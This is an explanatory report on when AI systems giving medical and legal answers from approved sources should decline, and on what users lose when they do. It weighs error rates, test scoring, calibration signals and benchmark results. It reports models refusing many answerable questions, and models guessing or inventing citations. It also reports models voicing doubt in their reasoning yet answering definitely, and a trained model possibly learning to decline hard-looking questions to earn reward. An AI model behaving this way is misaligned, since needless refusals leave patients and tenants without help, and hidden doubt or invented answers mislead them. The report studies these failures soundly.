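A system that answers all 300 questions on a test correctly could still plausibly have a true error rate of 1%. A system with that error rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of getting 300 answers in a row right. At that error rate, a service that gives 100,000 answers a month would give about 1,000 wrong ones.

Under the statistical *rule of three*, the upper limit on the error rate after n answers with no errors is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 answers without an error. Only answered questions count, so a system that declines 40% of the time would need about 5,000 test questions. Few developers will have enough test questions of the right kind for rare and serious mistakes, such as a fatal drug combination.

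### When users' questions differ from the test

All these guarantees depend on users' questions coming from the same mix as the test questions. Test questions tend to be more complete. An exam question names the tablets and gives the patient's age, whereas a user may mention only "blood-pressure tablets".

Suppose a system has a selective risk of 2% on questions that include all the necessary facts and 15% on vague ones. If 5% of the test questions it answers are vague, its overall selective risk is 2.65%. If half of the questions it answers for real users are vague, the same system with the same threshold has an overall selective risk of 8.5%.

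The right answers can also change. If a developer had set a confidence threshold in April 2026 using questions about English evictions, a confident answer about section 21 would have counted as correct. That answer became wrong for new notices when the new rules took effect on 1 May, but a model working from the old guidance would have been just as confident in it.

Novelty rejection helps only when the questions look different. It might catch the first questions about a new drug, but it would miss the eviction problem, because tenants asked the same questions in May as in April. The developer has to update the sources, write new test answers and set the threshold again.

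### Why tests reward guessing

Developers also choose between models by their test scores, and Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual scoring rewards guessing. When a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so guessing is better even when p is 0.01. In the threshold rule, this scoring makes D equal to W, so the threshold is zero.

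"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may rank "I don't know" below an answer that is rated "fair" despite containing factual errors.

The comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini shows how much the scoring matters. Kalai and colleagues report these SimpleQA results, and the last two rows follow from them.

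| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Selective risk | 57% | 79% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

If each error costs a point, GPT-5-mini is far ahead despite its lower accuracy, although both score below a model that declines every question.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a *confidence target*, t, in each test question and penalising errors to match. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. Some human exams work this way, including older versions of the American SAT.

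This is the threshold rule in another form, with t = 1 − D/W. The threshold of 0.8 for the tenant with an adviser corresponds to a penalty of 4 points per error, and the threshold of 0.4 for the tenant without one to two-thirds of a point. Artificial Analysis's net score subtracts one point per error, so it suits only people whose threshold is 0.5.

Stating the penalty for errors matters because a model can't otherwise determine how cautious to be. When the question made clear that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. So its accuracy is usually lower because it declines more questions, not because it has less knowledge. When the penalty is stated, one model can in principle perform best at every level of caution.

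Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence target. They also say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical because it varies with the problem and the user. Their tests can therefore show whether a model adjusts to a target, but someone still has to choose the target for a tenant or a patient. Stating a penalty also does not make a model well calibrated, since four leading models tested in February 2026 scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

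### Groups that lose when a system declines more

Letting a system decline when its confidence is below a threshold can improve its average accuracy while making it worse for some users. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested this with image and text models on five datasets, including chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose as the models declined more, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy fell for some groups.

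This happens when a model relies on a pattern that holds for most people but not for everyone. Suppose a housing system has learned the rules for tenants well and tends to apply them to lodgers too. Its answers to lodgers are then both wrong and confident, so a threshold removes fewer of them. In this invented example, 80 tenants and 20 lodgers each ask one question:

| | Right when it answers everyone | Right when it answers only if confident |
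|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 72 of 80 (90%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| Lodgers | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Everyone | 80 of 100 (80%) | 61 of 70 (87%) |

The developer sees accuracy rise from 80% to 87%. Lodgers get half as many answers as before, and those answers are less reliable. A guarantee on selective risk would not reveal the problem, because it covers the average over all users.

Separate thresholds for tenants and lodgers would help, if the system knows which one is asking. The developer would also need enough test questions from each group. By the rule of three, even showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 answers per group without an error. Jones and colleagues found that a better remedy was to train models to be about equally accurate across groups. With those models, declining improved accuracy for every group.

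### What one cost figure leaves out

W treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but some are much worse than others. A patient wrongly told that ibuprofen is safe with their tablets could suffer kidney damage, while one wrongly told to avoid it is left in pain or with a weaker painkiller. Chow allowed for such differences in 1957, noting that misreading a four as an asterisk might matter less than misreading it as a nine.

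Assigning a different harm score to each kind of error can change which reply is best. Suppose that wrongly saying "safe" about a drug combination scores 10, wrongly saying "avoid it" scores 3, and declining scores 2. If there is a 60% chance that the combination is safe, the average harm is 4 for saying "safe", 2 for declining, and 1.8 for saying "avoid it". The reply with the lowest average harm is a warning that is probably unnecessary. A system that gives this warning should explain that it is a precaution, or the patient may believe that the combination is known to be dangerous for them.

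An average also hides rare but severe harm. W is the same whether every wrong answer does 10 units of harm or 99 in 100 do none and the other does 1,000. A patient might reasonably accept the first risk, but not the second, to save a trip to the pharmacy. A developer can set a separate limit on the most serious errors, though the rule of three implies that such a limit is hard to verify.

A refusal and a wrong answer can also harm different people. New York's MyCity chatbot said that landlords could lock tenants out. A refusal would have left the landlord who asked without an answer, but much of the harm from the wrong answer would have fallen on the tenant. A system that considered only harm to the user would answer landlords too readily.

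Developers may be sued over a wrong answer, but they rarely bear the consequences for someone they turned away. If D is zero, the threshold is 1, and the system should decline every question it can't answer with certainty. Abdaljalil and colleagues assign no penalty to abstaining because, in science, endorsing an unsupported claim usually does more harm than withholding judgement. Assigning no penalty would ignore the harm of having no answer for a patient who needs to decide tonight whether to take a tablet.

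Varying the threshold by need also raises a fairness problem. In the ten-question example, people with an adviser get four answers, all correct, while people without one get nine, two of them wrong. Critics could fairly call that a less reliable service for people who already have less help. But giving everyone the stricter threshold would raise the total harm to people without an adviser from 26 to 36.

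## Whether models can tell when to decline

A threshold helps only if a system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A source-restricted system also has to detect when its sources don't settle a question and identify why, because the most useful reply depends on the reason.

### Five reasons to decline

| Reason | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The sources are silent | The user takes a new drug that no approved leaflet covers | Say so, and name someone who would know |
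| The sources conflict | Two patient guides differ on taking ibuprofen with amlodipine | Give both positions |
| The question lacks a fact | The user mentions "blood-pressure tablets" but not which ones | Ask for the name |
| The premise is false | A tenant asks how many days she has to move out after a 14-day notice, though the notice alone does not oblige her to leave | Correct the premise |
| The model is unsure | The passages contain the answer, but the model reads them differently each time | Decline, or pass the question to a person |

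A careful reader could compare the question with the sources and find a gap or conflict in the sources, or a missing fact or false premise in the question. Uncertainty, the other reason to decline, depends on the model, and a better model might understand the same passages without trouble. These reasons can overlap. For example, a tenant who asks how long she has to move out without saying where she lives has left out a fact and may also be wrong about the law.

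Researchers have listed further reasons to decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions that nobody can answer yet, questions of personal opinion, and questions whose answers may have changed since the model was trained. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) adds a mismatch in the level of detail, such as when a question asks for a city's average income but the source gives only two people's salaries. Medicine often has the reverse problem, because a trial reports an average effect and a patient wants to know what the drug will do for her.

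### Signals, and how each can mislead

The simplest signal is *stated confidence*, which a developer gets by asking the model how sure it is. When Muhamed and colleagues did this, models gave the highest confidence rating in more than 73% of their replies, but their accuracy was 40% to 69%. A threshold on these ratings does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because most of both have the same rating.

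Another signal is agreement across repeated answers, as in the two-answer method that Kalai and colleagues tested. Comparing answers catches guesses that vary between attempts, but not mistakes a model makes every time, such as stating England's old eviction rules. The software must also match answers that mean the same thing in different words, such as "two weeks" and "14 days".

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model assigns, as it writes, to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the probability of each option's letter is a natural measure of confidence. Longer answers are harder to judge because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a fifty-word answer about 0.005. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building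 Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, warn that whole-answer probabilities can favour an answer merely for being short. Averaging over the words removes that bias, but a common falsehood can still score highly because its wording is familiar. Some developers also withhold token probabilities, which is why Machcha and colleagues could not include OpenAI's reasoning models in part of their study.

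A *sufficiency check* suits source-restricted answering better, because it tests whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. However, a model usually does the checking, and it may fill a gap in the passages from its training data without detecting the gap. For example, if its training data identified ramipril as an ACE inhibitor, it may accept a passage about ACE inhibitors as enough to answer a question about ramipril, even though the passage never mentions the drug. The result is harmless in this case, but a model could supply an outdated rule in the same way.

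Developers can also train a model to decline when the evidence is missing. But the model may learn a shortcut, such as declining whenever a question looks difficult. This would earn rewards in training but leave some users without answers that the sources contain.

### How often models answer when they should decline

AbstentionBench combines 20 question sets, which include more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues defined abstention broadly, so a model could pass by saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty, pointing out the problem or answering only part of the question. A small language model marked the responses, and its marks matched people's on 88% of a sample.

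Results varied widely by type of question. Models recognised that they should decline almost all the questions in one set about things nobody knows, but almost none of the incomplete medical questions in a set called MediQ. Larger models were hardly better. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) performed similarly. On questions whose answers had changed since training, models that gave more correct answers tended to be worse at declining. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

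Machcha and colleagues studied how models handle missing medical facts using MedAbstain, a test built from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They had a model remove the most informative clue from each question, and compared versions with and without an option to abstain. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models never chose to abstain, even when the clue was missing.

That result is less damning than it looks, because the prompt told the models that one option was correct and asked for their "best effort" to select it. Some questions could also be answered without the missing clue. With no option to abstain, GPT-4.1 chose the original answer to 69% of one set of exam questions without the clue, compared with 82% with it. Human reviewers thought declining was right for 38 of 49 altered questions. The open Qwen models in that comparison declined 5 of the 38.

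*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tests the newest models on a legal task. Each question shows part of a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model must pick the earlier case's *holding*, or what the court decided. The original test has 5,314 questions, each with five possible holdings. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 questions replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

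Demir compared ordinary language models with *decision models*, which give each option a probability and write no text. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right holding was there |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
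| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

A lawyer who chose between models by ordinary accuracy scores alone would miss some of these differences. On the original questions, where the right holding is always present, pplx-decider and Gemini 3.8 Flash tie at about 88%. When the right holding is missing, pplx-decider picks a wrong one much more often than Gemini does.

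The decision models' probabilities are more useful than their final choices suggest. Between 73% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, the probability of "none" is higher for a question with the right holding missing than for one with it present. A developer can therefore set a threshold on that probability and adjust it for different users. The signal can still fail. Demir cites an audit in which Jev's confidence sometimes stayed high when it had no relevant information.

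Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are low-cost models, and Demir ran them with reasoning turned on but at its lowest setting. Neither Demir nor the other benchmark studies in this section tested the strongest current models. The closest evidence for one of those models is Claude Fable 5.2's result on AA-Omniscience, but that benchmark tests factual recall, so it cannot show whether the model would notice a gap in a set of documents.

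### Declining when the answer is there

Jev made the fewest wrong picks in Demir's test, but it also rejected about one in four questions for which the right holding was on the list. A system can make many of these false abstentions and still look safe.

In MedAbstain, Machcha and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the option to abstain and asked it to reason step by step. It declined 60% of the complete exam questions and 71% of those with the key clue removed, so the missing clue made little difference to its decision. On the complete questions, the option cut wrong answers from 47% to 13% of the total, but it also cut right answers from 53% to 27%. Under the costs used for the two tenants in the previous section, this trade would help someone who has an adviser and slightly harm someone who doesn't.

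Four worked examples in the prompt reduced the model's refusal rate on complete questions from 60% to 17%. A developer who tested only one version of the prompt would have been badly misled about how the model behaves.

RefusalBench measures both kinds of error on questions with passages supplied, which is close to how a source-restricted system works. Muhamed and colleagues began with two sets of 100 questions that leading models could answer from the passages. They then used models to introduce flaws, following 176 recipes, which produced 1,600 single-document cases and 1,506 multi-document cases. A competent reader should still answer if the flaw is slight, but should decline if it is moderate or severe. The researchers tested more than 30 model versions, the newest from mid-2025.

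On RefusalBench's single-document cases, GPT-4o answered only about 4% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Other models showed the reverse pattern, and models that made fewer errors of one kind usually made more of the other. In AbstentionBench, however, models seldom declined questions they should have answered. One reason may be that the answerable questions in RefusalBench contained slight flaws, which could lead a cautious model to refuse.

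The models also had to give a reason for each refusal by choosing one of six codes. Claude Sonnet 4 did best when there was a single document, refusing for the right reason in 73% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, its score fell to 36%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47%. These scores count a refusal for the wrong reason as a failure, so users would not necessarily have received wrong answers in the remaining cases.

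The reason a model gives for declining still matters to the user. The models often reported missing information when the real problem was an ambiguous question or the wrong level of detail. A patient who hasn't named her tablets will probably give up if a chatbot tells her that its sources do not cover them, when it could have asked which tablets she meant and then answered.

### More reasoning and more searching

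*Reasoning models* work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train many of them by rewarding correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with versions of the same models that lacked the added reasoning training. The reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining when they should, and they also did worse in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises.

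The written reasoning suggested how this happens. Sometimes the model made up the missing fact and used it to solve the problem. In other cases it expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A patient or lawyer who sees only the final reply would not know about the doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers teach models to commit to an answer.

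Giving a model more time to reason has smaller effects. In one of the reasoning models, longer reasoning improved accuracy on mathematics questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Muhamed and colleagues found that extra reasoning changed Claude Sonnet 4's score for refusing correctly by less than one percentage point. The evidence against reasoning training is therefore stronger than the evidence against longer reasoning, but it comes from only two pairs of old models.

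A search tool lets a model look for facts it lacks, which could make it a better remedy. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without one. Half of the 1,188 questions were answerable and half were not, and the two halves were similar in length and subject. The models could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

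On average, search raised the share of answerable questions that models answered correctly from 55.5% to 68.8%. The share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these changes in relative terms, as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss.

Much of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. No other model lost more than six points, and one improved slightly. Without Hermes3-3B, the average fall is about 2.5 points. Search did not cause a general collapse in abstention, but it did not help the models recognise unanswerable questions either.

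Models with search did worst on questions that left out a necessary fact, declining only 22% of them. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. A search will find a good page about either, but nothing on the page will show which one the user meant. The tenant who doesn't say where she lives poses the same problem.

Search helped models abstain when it returned a document that directly showed the question had no answer. Pages that curators might otherwise leave out may therefore be useful. For example, a leaflet stating that nobody has studied a drug in pregnancy gives the system a source for saying that the answer is unknown. Without that leaflet, the search might return trials in other adults, and the model might apply their results to a pregnant patient.

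### Telling a model not to guess

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline. Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing when a model should not give a definite answer. Models then abstained more often when they should have, without many more needless refusals.

In MedAbstain, adding an option to abstain had a larger effect than removing the key clue. This is partly due to the design, because a model can't choose to abstain on a multiple-choice question unless that option is listed. Bigger models, worked examples and prompts for step-by-step reasoning didn't consistently improve results.

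Machcha and colleagues also conclude that adding an option to decline made most models more uncertain. They measured uncertainty by the number of options that conformal prediction, described earlier, kept as plausible. An extra option can increase that number even if the model's confidence stays the same. In one setting, GPT-4o-mini kept all five options before the addition and all six after it, which is no evidence that its confidence changed. The practical advice to offer the option still holds, because a system needs an accepted way to decline.

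*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) uses 1,000 US court opinions to test models. In two of its tasks, a model reads a legal question based on a case and must name from memory the authorities that the court cited. None of the 21 models scored above 7 out of 100 on these tasks, so a model that could tell when to decline would have declined nearly every question.

Chen and colleagues found that the 21 models they studied rarely admitted uncertainty when they failed. Instead, they gave a specific citation or case name in more than 94% of failures for 20 of the models and in 89% for GPT-5-mini.

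They then told three models to give a citation only if they were certain of it, and otherwise to say that they could not verify it. The table shows what share of the failures on the two citation tasks still cited a specific authority.

| Model | Original prompt | "Do not guess" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The models gave almost no correct citations with either prompt. The instruction made two of the models less misleading, but it could not supply knowledge they lacked. A lawyer would get fewer false leads but would still have to find the cases elsewhere.

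All three are small open models, so the result may not hold for larger ones. The figures also overstate how many citations the models invented, because Chen and colleagues accepted only authorities that the court had cited. A real, relevant case that the court did not mention counted as a failure. The original prompt also told the models to list citations directly, which probably discouraged them from declining.

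### Training models to decline

Ordinary training changes how often a model declines to answer, sometimes for the worse. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Training on example conversations, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, improved abstention on most types of question. But the example conversations worsened abstention on questions that lacked a needed fact, perhaps because few of the conversations contained such questions. A final stage that rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct then reduced abstention.

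Muhamed and colleagues found that training on pairs of answers helped OLMo 2, another open model, refuse for the right reason. The version with 7 billion parameters gained the most, more than tripling its score. Scores were still very low, and even the largest version reached only 19%.

A more direct approach is to build a *reward model*, which scores another model's answers so that the other model can learn to produce answers that score highly. Franzone and colleagues built one for law in September 2026. They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question they assembled six sets of passages, three with the passage that contains the answer and three without it. Four models answered the question from each set, and another model judged the answers.

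The result was 1,220 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same question. The better answer was the one that used the passages more faithfully, correctly or completely, or a refusal if the passages did not contain the answer. Training a small open model, Ministral-8B, raised its accuracy at identifying the better answer from 59% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

About three-quarters of that gain came from reducing differences in length between the answers. Refusals are usually short and full answers long, so a model can appear to prefer well-supported answers when it is only responding to length. Training on the original pairs and a general set reached only 66%, compared with 85% after the researchers rewrote refusals and worse answers to bring their lengths closer to those of the better answers.

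The training also helped with US housing law, a different subject in a different country. Before training, Ministral-8B preferred "Yes" for almost every yes-or-no question about state housing statutes. It was right on all the questions whose answer was "Yes" and on 0.3% of those whose answer was "No". After training, it was right on 61% of the "Yes" questions and 74% of the "No" questions. A reward model with the original bias toward "Yes" could have trained a chatbot to tell tenants that they must leave, whatever the law was.

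Franzone and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their reward model, so its effect on the answers users would see is unknown. They tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the final test included only 156 of the legal pairs.

Demir trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions, and the results depended on the training data. Before training, the model chose "none" for 58% of the questions that had a correct holding. Training on 10,000 questions with their correct answers cut that to 7% and raised overall accuracy from 44% to 75%. But when no holding was correct, the trained model picked one anyway 38% of the time, up from 22% before training.

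A second version learned only from Jev's probabilities and became almost as cautious as Jev. It wrongly chose "none" for 25% of the questions that had a correct holding, and picked a holding for 31% of those that did not. Training can therefore make either kind of error more common, and a developer who looks only at accuracy may not notice which.

### Asking a second model

A developer can also use a second model to check the first model's answers, without changing the first. Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and marked the rest for a person to review. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, at about 1% extra cost. This works better than asking one model twice if the two models make different mistakes, but it doesn't help when both learned the same outdated rule.

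The tradeoff was more unnecessary reviews. The share of questions marked for review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A law firm can give those questions to a junior lawyer, who would need to read the cases anyway. But a tenant using the system alone has no reviewer, so marking her question for review amounts to refusing to answer it.

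## What people lose when a system declines

A tenant whose question goes to a reviewer she doesn't have gets no answer. Whether a developer should accept that depends on what a wrong answer would do to her, and on what she does instead. The argument for declining has four premises:

1. Wrong medical or legal advice can do serious harm.
2. Outside its approved sources, an AI system is not reliable enough to give such advice.
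3. A user who is refused will turn to something at least as good.
4. The refusal itself does no harm.

Together, these claims support declining whenever the approved sources don't cover a question. The argument depends mostly on the two claims about refused users. If both are true, declining does users no harm, and under the threshold rule a system should decline unless it is certain. These two claims are also the hardest for a developer to check, because the logs don't show what a refused user does after closing the chat.

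### Wrong advice and unreliable answers

Missing advice can do the same serious harm as wrong advice. Wrong advice can lead a patient on ramipril and a diuretic to damage her kidneys, or a tenant to give up her home. Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales, reports in its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* that more people are using and trusting language models for financial advice, and that the advice lacks nuance. But a tenant who gets no advice may never learn that her landlord needs a court order, and may move out on day 14 just as if a chatbot had told her to.

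AI systems are more reliable outside approved sources now than they were in 2024. The best models invent almost no statute sections, even from memory, though Claude Fable 5.2 still gets about one in eight factual recall questions wrong. A model's reliability also varies from fact to fact, so a rule that refuses every question the approved sources don't cover will block some that the model would have answered well.

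Some serious errors also have little to do with missing sources. The UK government's Medguard project tested an AI system's ability to spot unsafe prescriptions in real NHS records. Across 277 cases that experts reviewed, the system detected every known prescribing problem but raised false alarms for 17% of patients, according to *Building better frontline services*, a government page. It both identified all the relevant problems and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. Its main weakness was reasoning about the individual patient, which better approved documents would not fix.

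### Where refused users go

Human advice seems to work well for those who get it. AdviceUK, a membership body for independent advice charities, commissioned a survey of 3,014 people in July 2026. Of those who had received free, independent advice, 74% said the advice had solved or improved their problem, or stopped it getting worse, according to *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (AdviceUK, 2026). The survey had no comparison group, so some of those problems might have eased without advice.

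Getting that advice is harder. Among people who sought it, 31% had at least one problem for which help was unavailable, took more than a month or had not yet arrived, according to AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026). A tenant with 14 days' notice cannot wait that long. In a separate survey of AdviceUK's member organisations, 51% of those that replied had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity. AdviceUK campaigns for more funding, so it has an interest in high figures, but the 31% also leaves out people who never sought advice.

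Access to doctors is uneven too. In the KFF poll described earlier, about a fifth of those who used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and nearly as many cited not having a regular provider. Telling these people to see a doctor doesn't remove either obstacle.

The best evidence that people lose little when a system declines comes from JUSTICE's survey of people in legal disputes. Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, so most would have had somewhere else to turn after a refusal. However, this figure doesn't measure the quality of their other sources, and chatbot users were less likely than others to have consulted a solicitor.

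Some users try another chatbot when one refuses them. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed six people in the United States who used language models for mental health support. One of them switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused her. She said Gemini couldn't go as deep as she wanted but could at least guide her. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but switching is easy. In the AdviceUK survey, 35% of UK adults had already used an AI tool for help with problems such as money, housing or the law.

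A source-restricted system may decline a question because answers from a model's memory are too risky. If the user then asks a general-purpose model that answers from memory, she takes the risk that the policy was meant to spare her, and the refusal protects only the first system's developer.

The Centre for Homelessness Impact, a British research charity, is running a trial that may show how much access to answers helps people. It is testing a housing chatbot that uses only trusted sources, including Shelter, Citizens Advice and government guidance. The chatbot gives tailored advice and drafts letters to landlords and councils. The trial will measure whether people with access to the chatbot are less likely to end up being owed homelessness help by their council.

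### The potential harm of doing nothing

The most detailed evidence on the effects of missing advice comes from medicine. Advice can cause a *harm of commission* by recommending something wrong, or a *harm of omission* by failing to recommend something needed. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a test that counts both, which they expanded in 2026.

The test uses 100 real consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice about a patient. Across these cases, the researchers listed 4,249 tests, drugs, referrals and other steps that a doctor might plausibly consider. Three doctors rated each step from 1 to 9. A step rated 7 or more belongs in the plan, and one rated 3 or less does not. Leaving out a step rated 9 counts as a severe error of omission, and recommending one rated 1 counts as a severe error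 of commission.

The 2026 version gives each system every case in its original form and in ten altered forms, for a total of 1,100 tasks. The system writes a plan in its own words, and other models match the plan to the rated steps. On a sample of 1,410 ratings, this automatic marking agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, telling her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs. A system that gave no advice would have left the appointment in place.

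The potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% of cases for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A "Do Nothing" reference, which never recommends any action, had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst system.

The high share of omissions partly reflects how the test works. In the 2025 version, omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, compared with about 64% for a program that picked steps at random.

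The four clinical RAG tools had the lowest rates of potential severe harm. Their performance also dropped less than that of general-purpose models when the researchers altered the cases, and they performed best without needing a prompt that asked for a complete plan. The tools may not be typical, because companies decided whether to give the researchers automated access. Wu and colleagues approached seven companies for the 2025 version, and only AMBOSS and Glass Health took part.

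This result is good evidence for drawing on professional sources, but not for declining to answer. NOHARM counts a needed step as missing whether a tool overlooked it or declined to discuss the case, so a tool that often declined would have scored closer to "Do Nothing".

The figures also allow a rough test of the claim that refused users find something as good elsewhere. Suppose every refused patient either gets perfect advice elsewhere or gets nothing, and those who get nothing face the 37% rate. For a system with a rate of 2.9%, refusing does more harm than answering if more than about 8% of refused patients get nothing (0.08 × 37% ≈ 3%). For a system with a rate of 24.6%, the threshold is about two-thirds.

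Real break-even points could be higher or lower. A well-designed system declines the cases it is least sure of, and its error rate on those cases is above its average, which favours refusing. But the advice people get instead is never perfect. In the 2025 version, ten doctors worked through 30 of the cases with ordinary reference works and no AI, and they scored lower on safety than the best model.

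### How far the NOHARM figures carry over

"Do Nothing" differs from a refusal with a referral. In the 2025 version, the equivalent reference reassured every patient and recommended no tests or treatment. Reassurance can stop a worried person from seeking further help, whereas a refusal that says "see a doctor today" may prompt her to seek it. In some cases a referral or a trip to the emergency department is one of the needed steps, so a refusal that recommends it would avoid part of the 37%.

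The choice of cases also raises the figure. Each case began with a doctor who needed help, and the researchers then selected those with enough detail and clinical importance. A random sample of patients' questions would include far more for which doing nothing is harmless. NOHARM also measures experts' judgments of potential harm rather than outcomes in patients. Wu and colleagues warn against treating its rates as the frequency of real injuries.

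NOHARM does not cover law, but lawyers can do harm by omission too, as the lawyer in *Togstad v. Vesely* did when he failed to mention the deadline for suing.

The 2025 version scored 31 models on *restraint*, the share of their recommended steps that experts considered appropriate rather than uncertain, and found that safety peaked at intermediate restraint. Models that recommended too freely did harm. Very selective models, including several from OpenAI, also did harm because they left out things that patients needed. A prompt that made GPT-5 less restrained raised its safety score. The same change lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had started with little restraint.

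Restraint describes how selective an answer is, so the finding applies only by analogy to abstention, where the system gives no answer. It applies more directly to partial answers, since a system that removes every doubtful statement may remove the one the patient needed.

### What doctors lose

Doctors should lose less than patients when a system refuses to answer, because doctors have other references, but the NOHARM team's 2026 trial helps show how much they still lose. In the trial, 101 physicians, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine, each wrote plans for six cases. They used ordinary references and no AI for two cases, a chat tool running GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for two. The order varied, and the researchers marked all 606 plans in the same way as the models' plans.

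In one trial, physicians' plans had less potential for harm when the physicians had AI assistance than when they had only conventional references. Internet search and standard medical reference works were among those references, but they did not fully make up for the lack of AI. A refusal affects a doctor in roughly the same way as losing access to a chatbot, although doctors in the trial went without it for the whole case rather than for a single question.

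The physicians' plans and the model's advice also each included useful recommendations that the other lacked. When the researchers combined each physician's plan with everything GPT-5.4 had recommended, the result scored higher than GPT-5.4's advice alone. In practice, physicians who used the chat tool sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better.

The trial used written cases and volunteer physicians recruited through social media and hospital mailing lists. Its results support giving doctors a second opinion, but GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model, so they don't show whether a model confined to approved sources would help as much.

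### How people receive a refusal

A refusal can also hurt the person who receives it. Tang and colleagues asked 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the middle of the scale. Together, the two groups rated the immediate effect as slightly harmful (3.49) and the long-term effect as about neutral (4.07).

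People disagreed more widely than those averages suggest, and the interviews help to explain why. One man had been chatting with a model about how alcohol affects him more as he ages. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt infantilised, because he already knew he could see a doctor, and he began to wonder how the system would use what he had told it. A woman said she felt ashamed the first few times a system refused her requests.

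Another man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Others could not get the recommended help or were afraid to use it. One woman avoided the US crisis line 988 because it had once checked her location, and she feared a call could bring police to her home.

The ten professionals in the interviews saw these dangers too. One said that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". The group still generally favoured referring people in crisis to a human, because nobody can predict how such a person will interpret a model's reply. One of them pointed out that a therapist who has to break a client's trust can work to repair it afterwards, which a chatbot may not be able to do.

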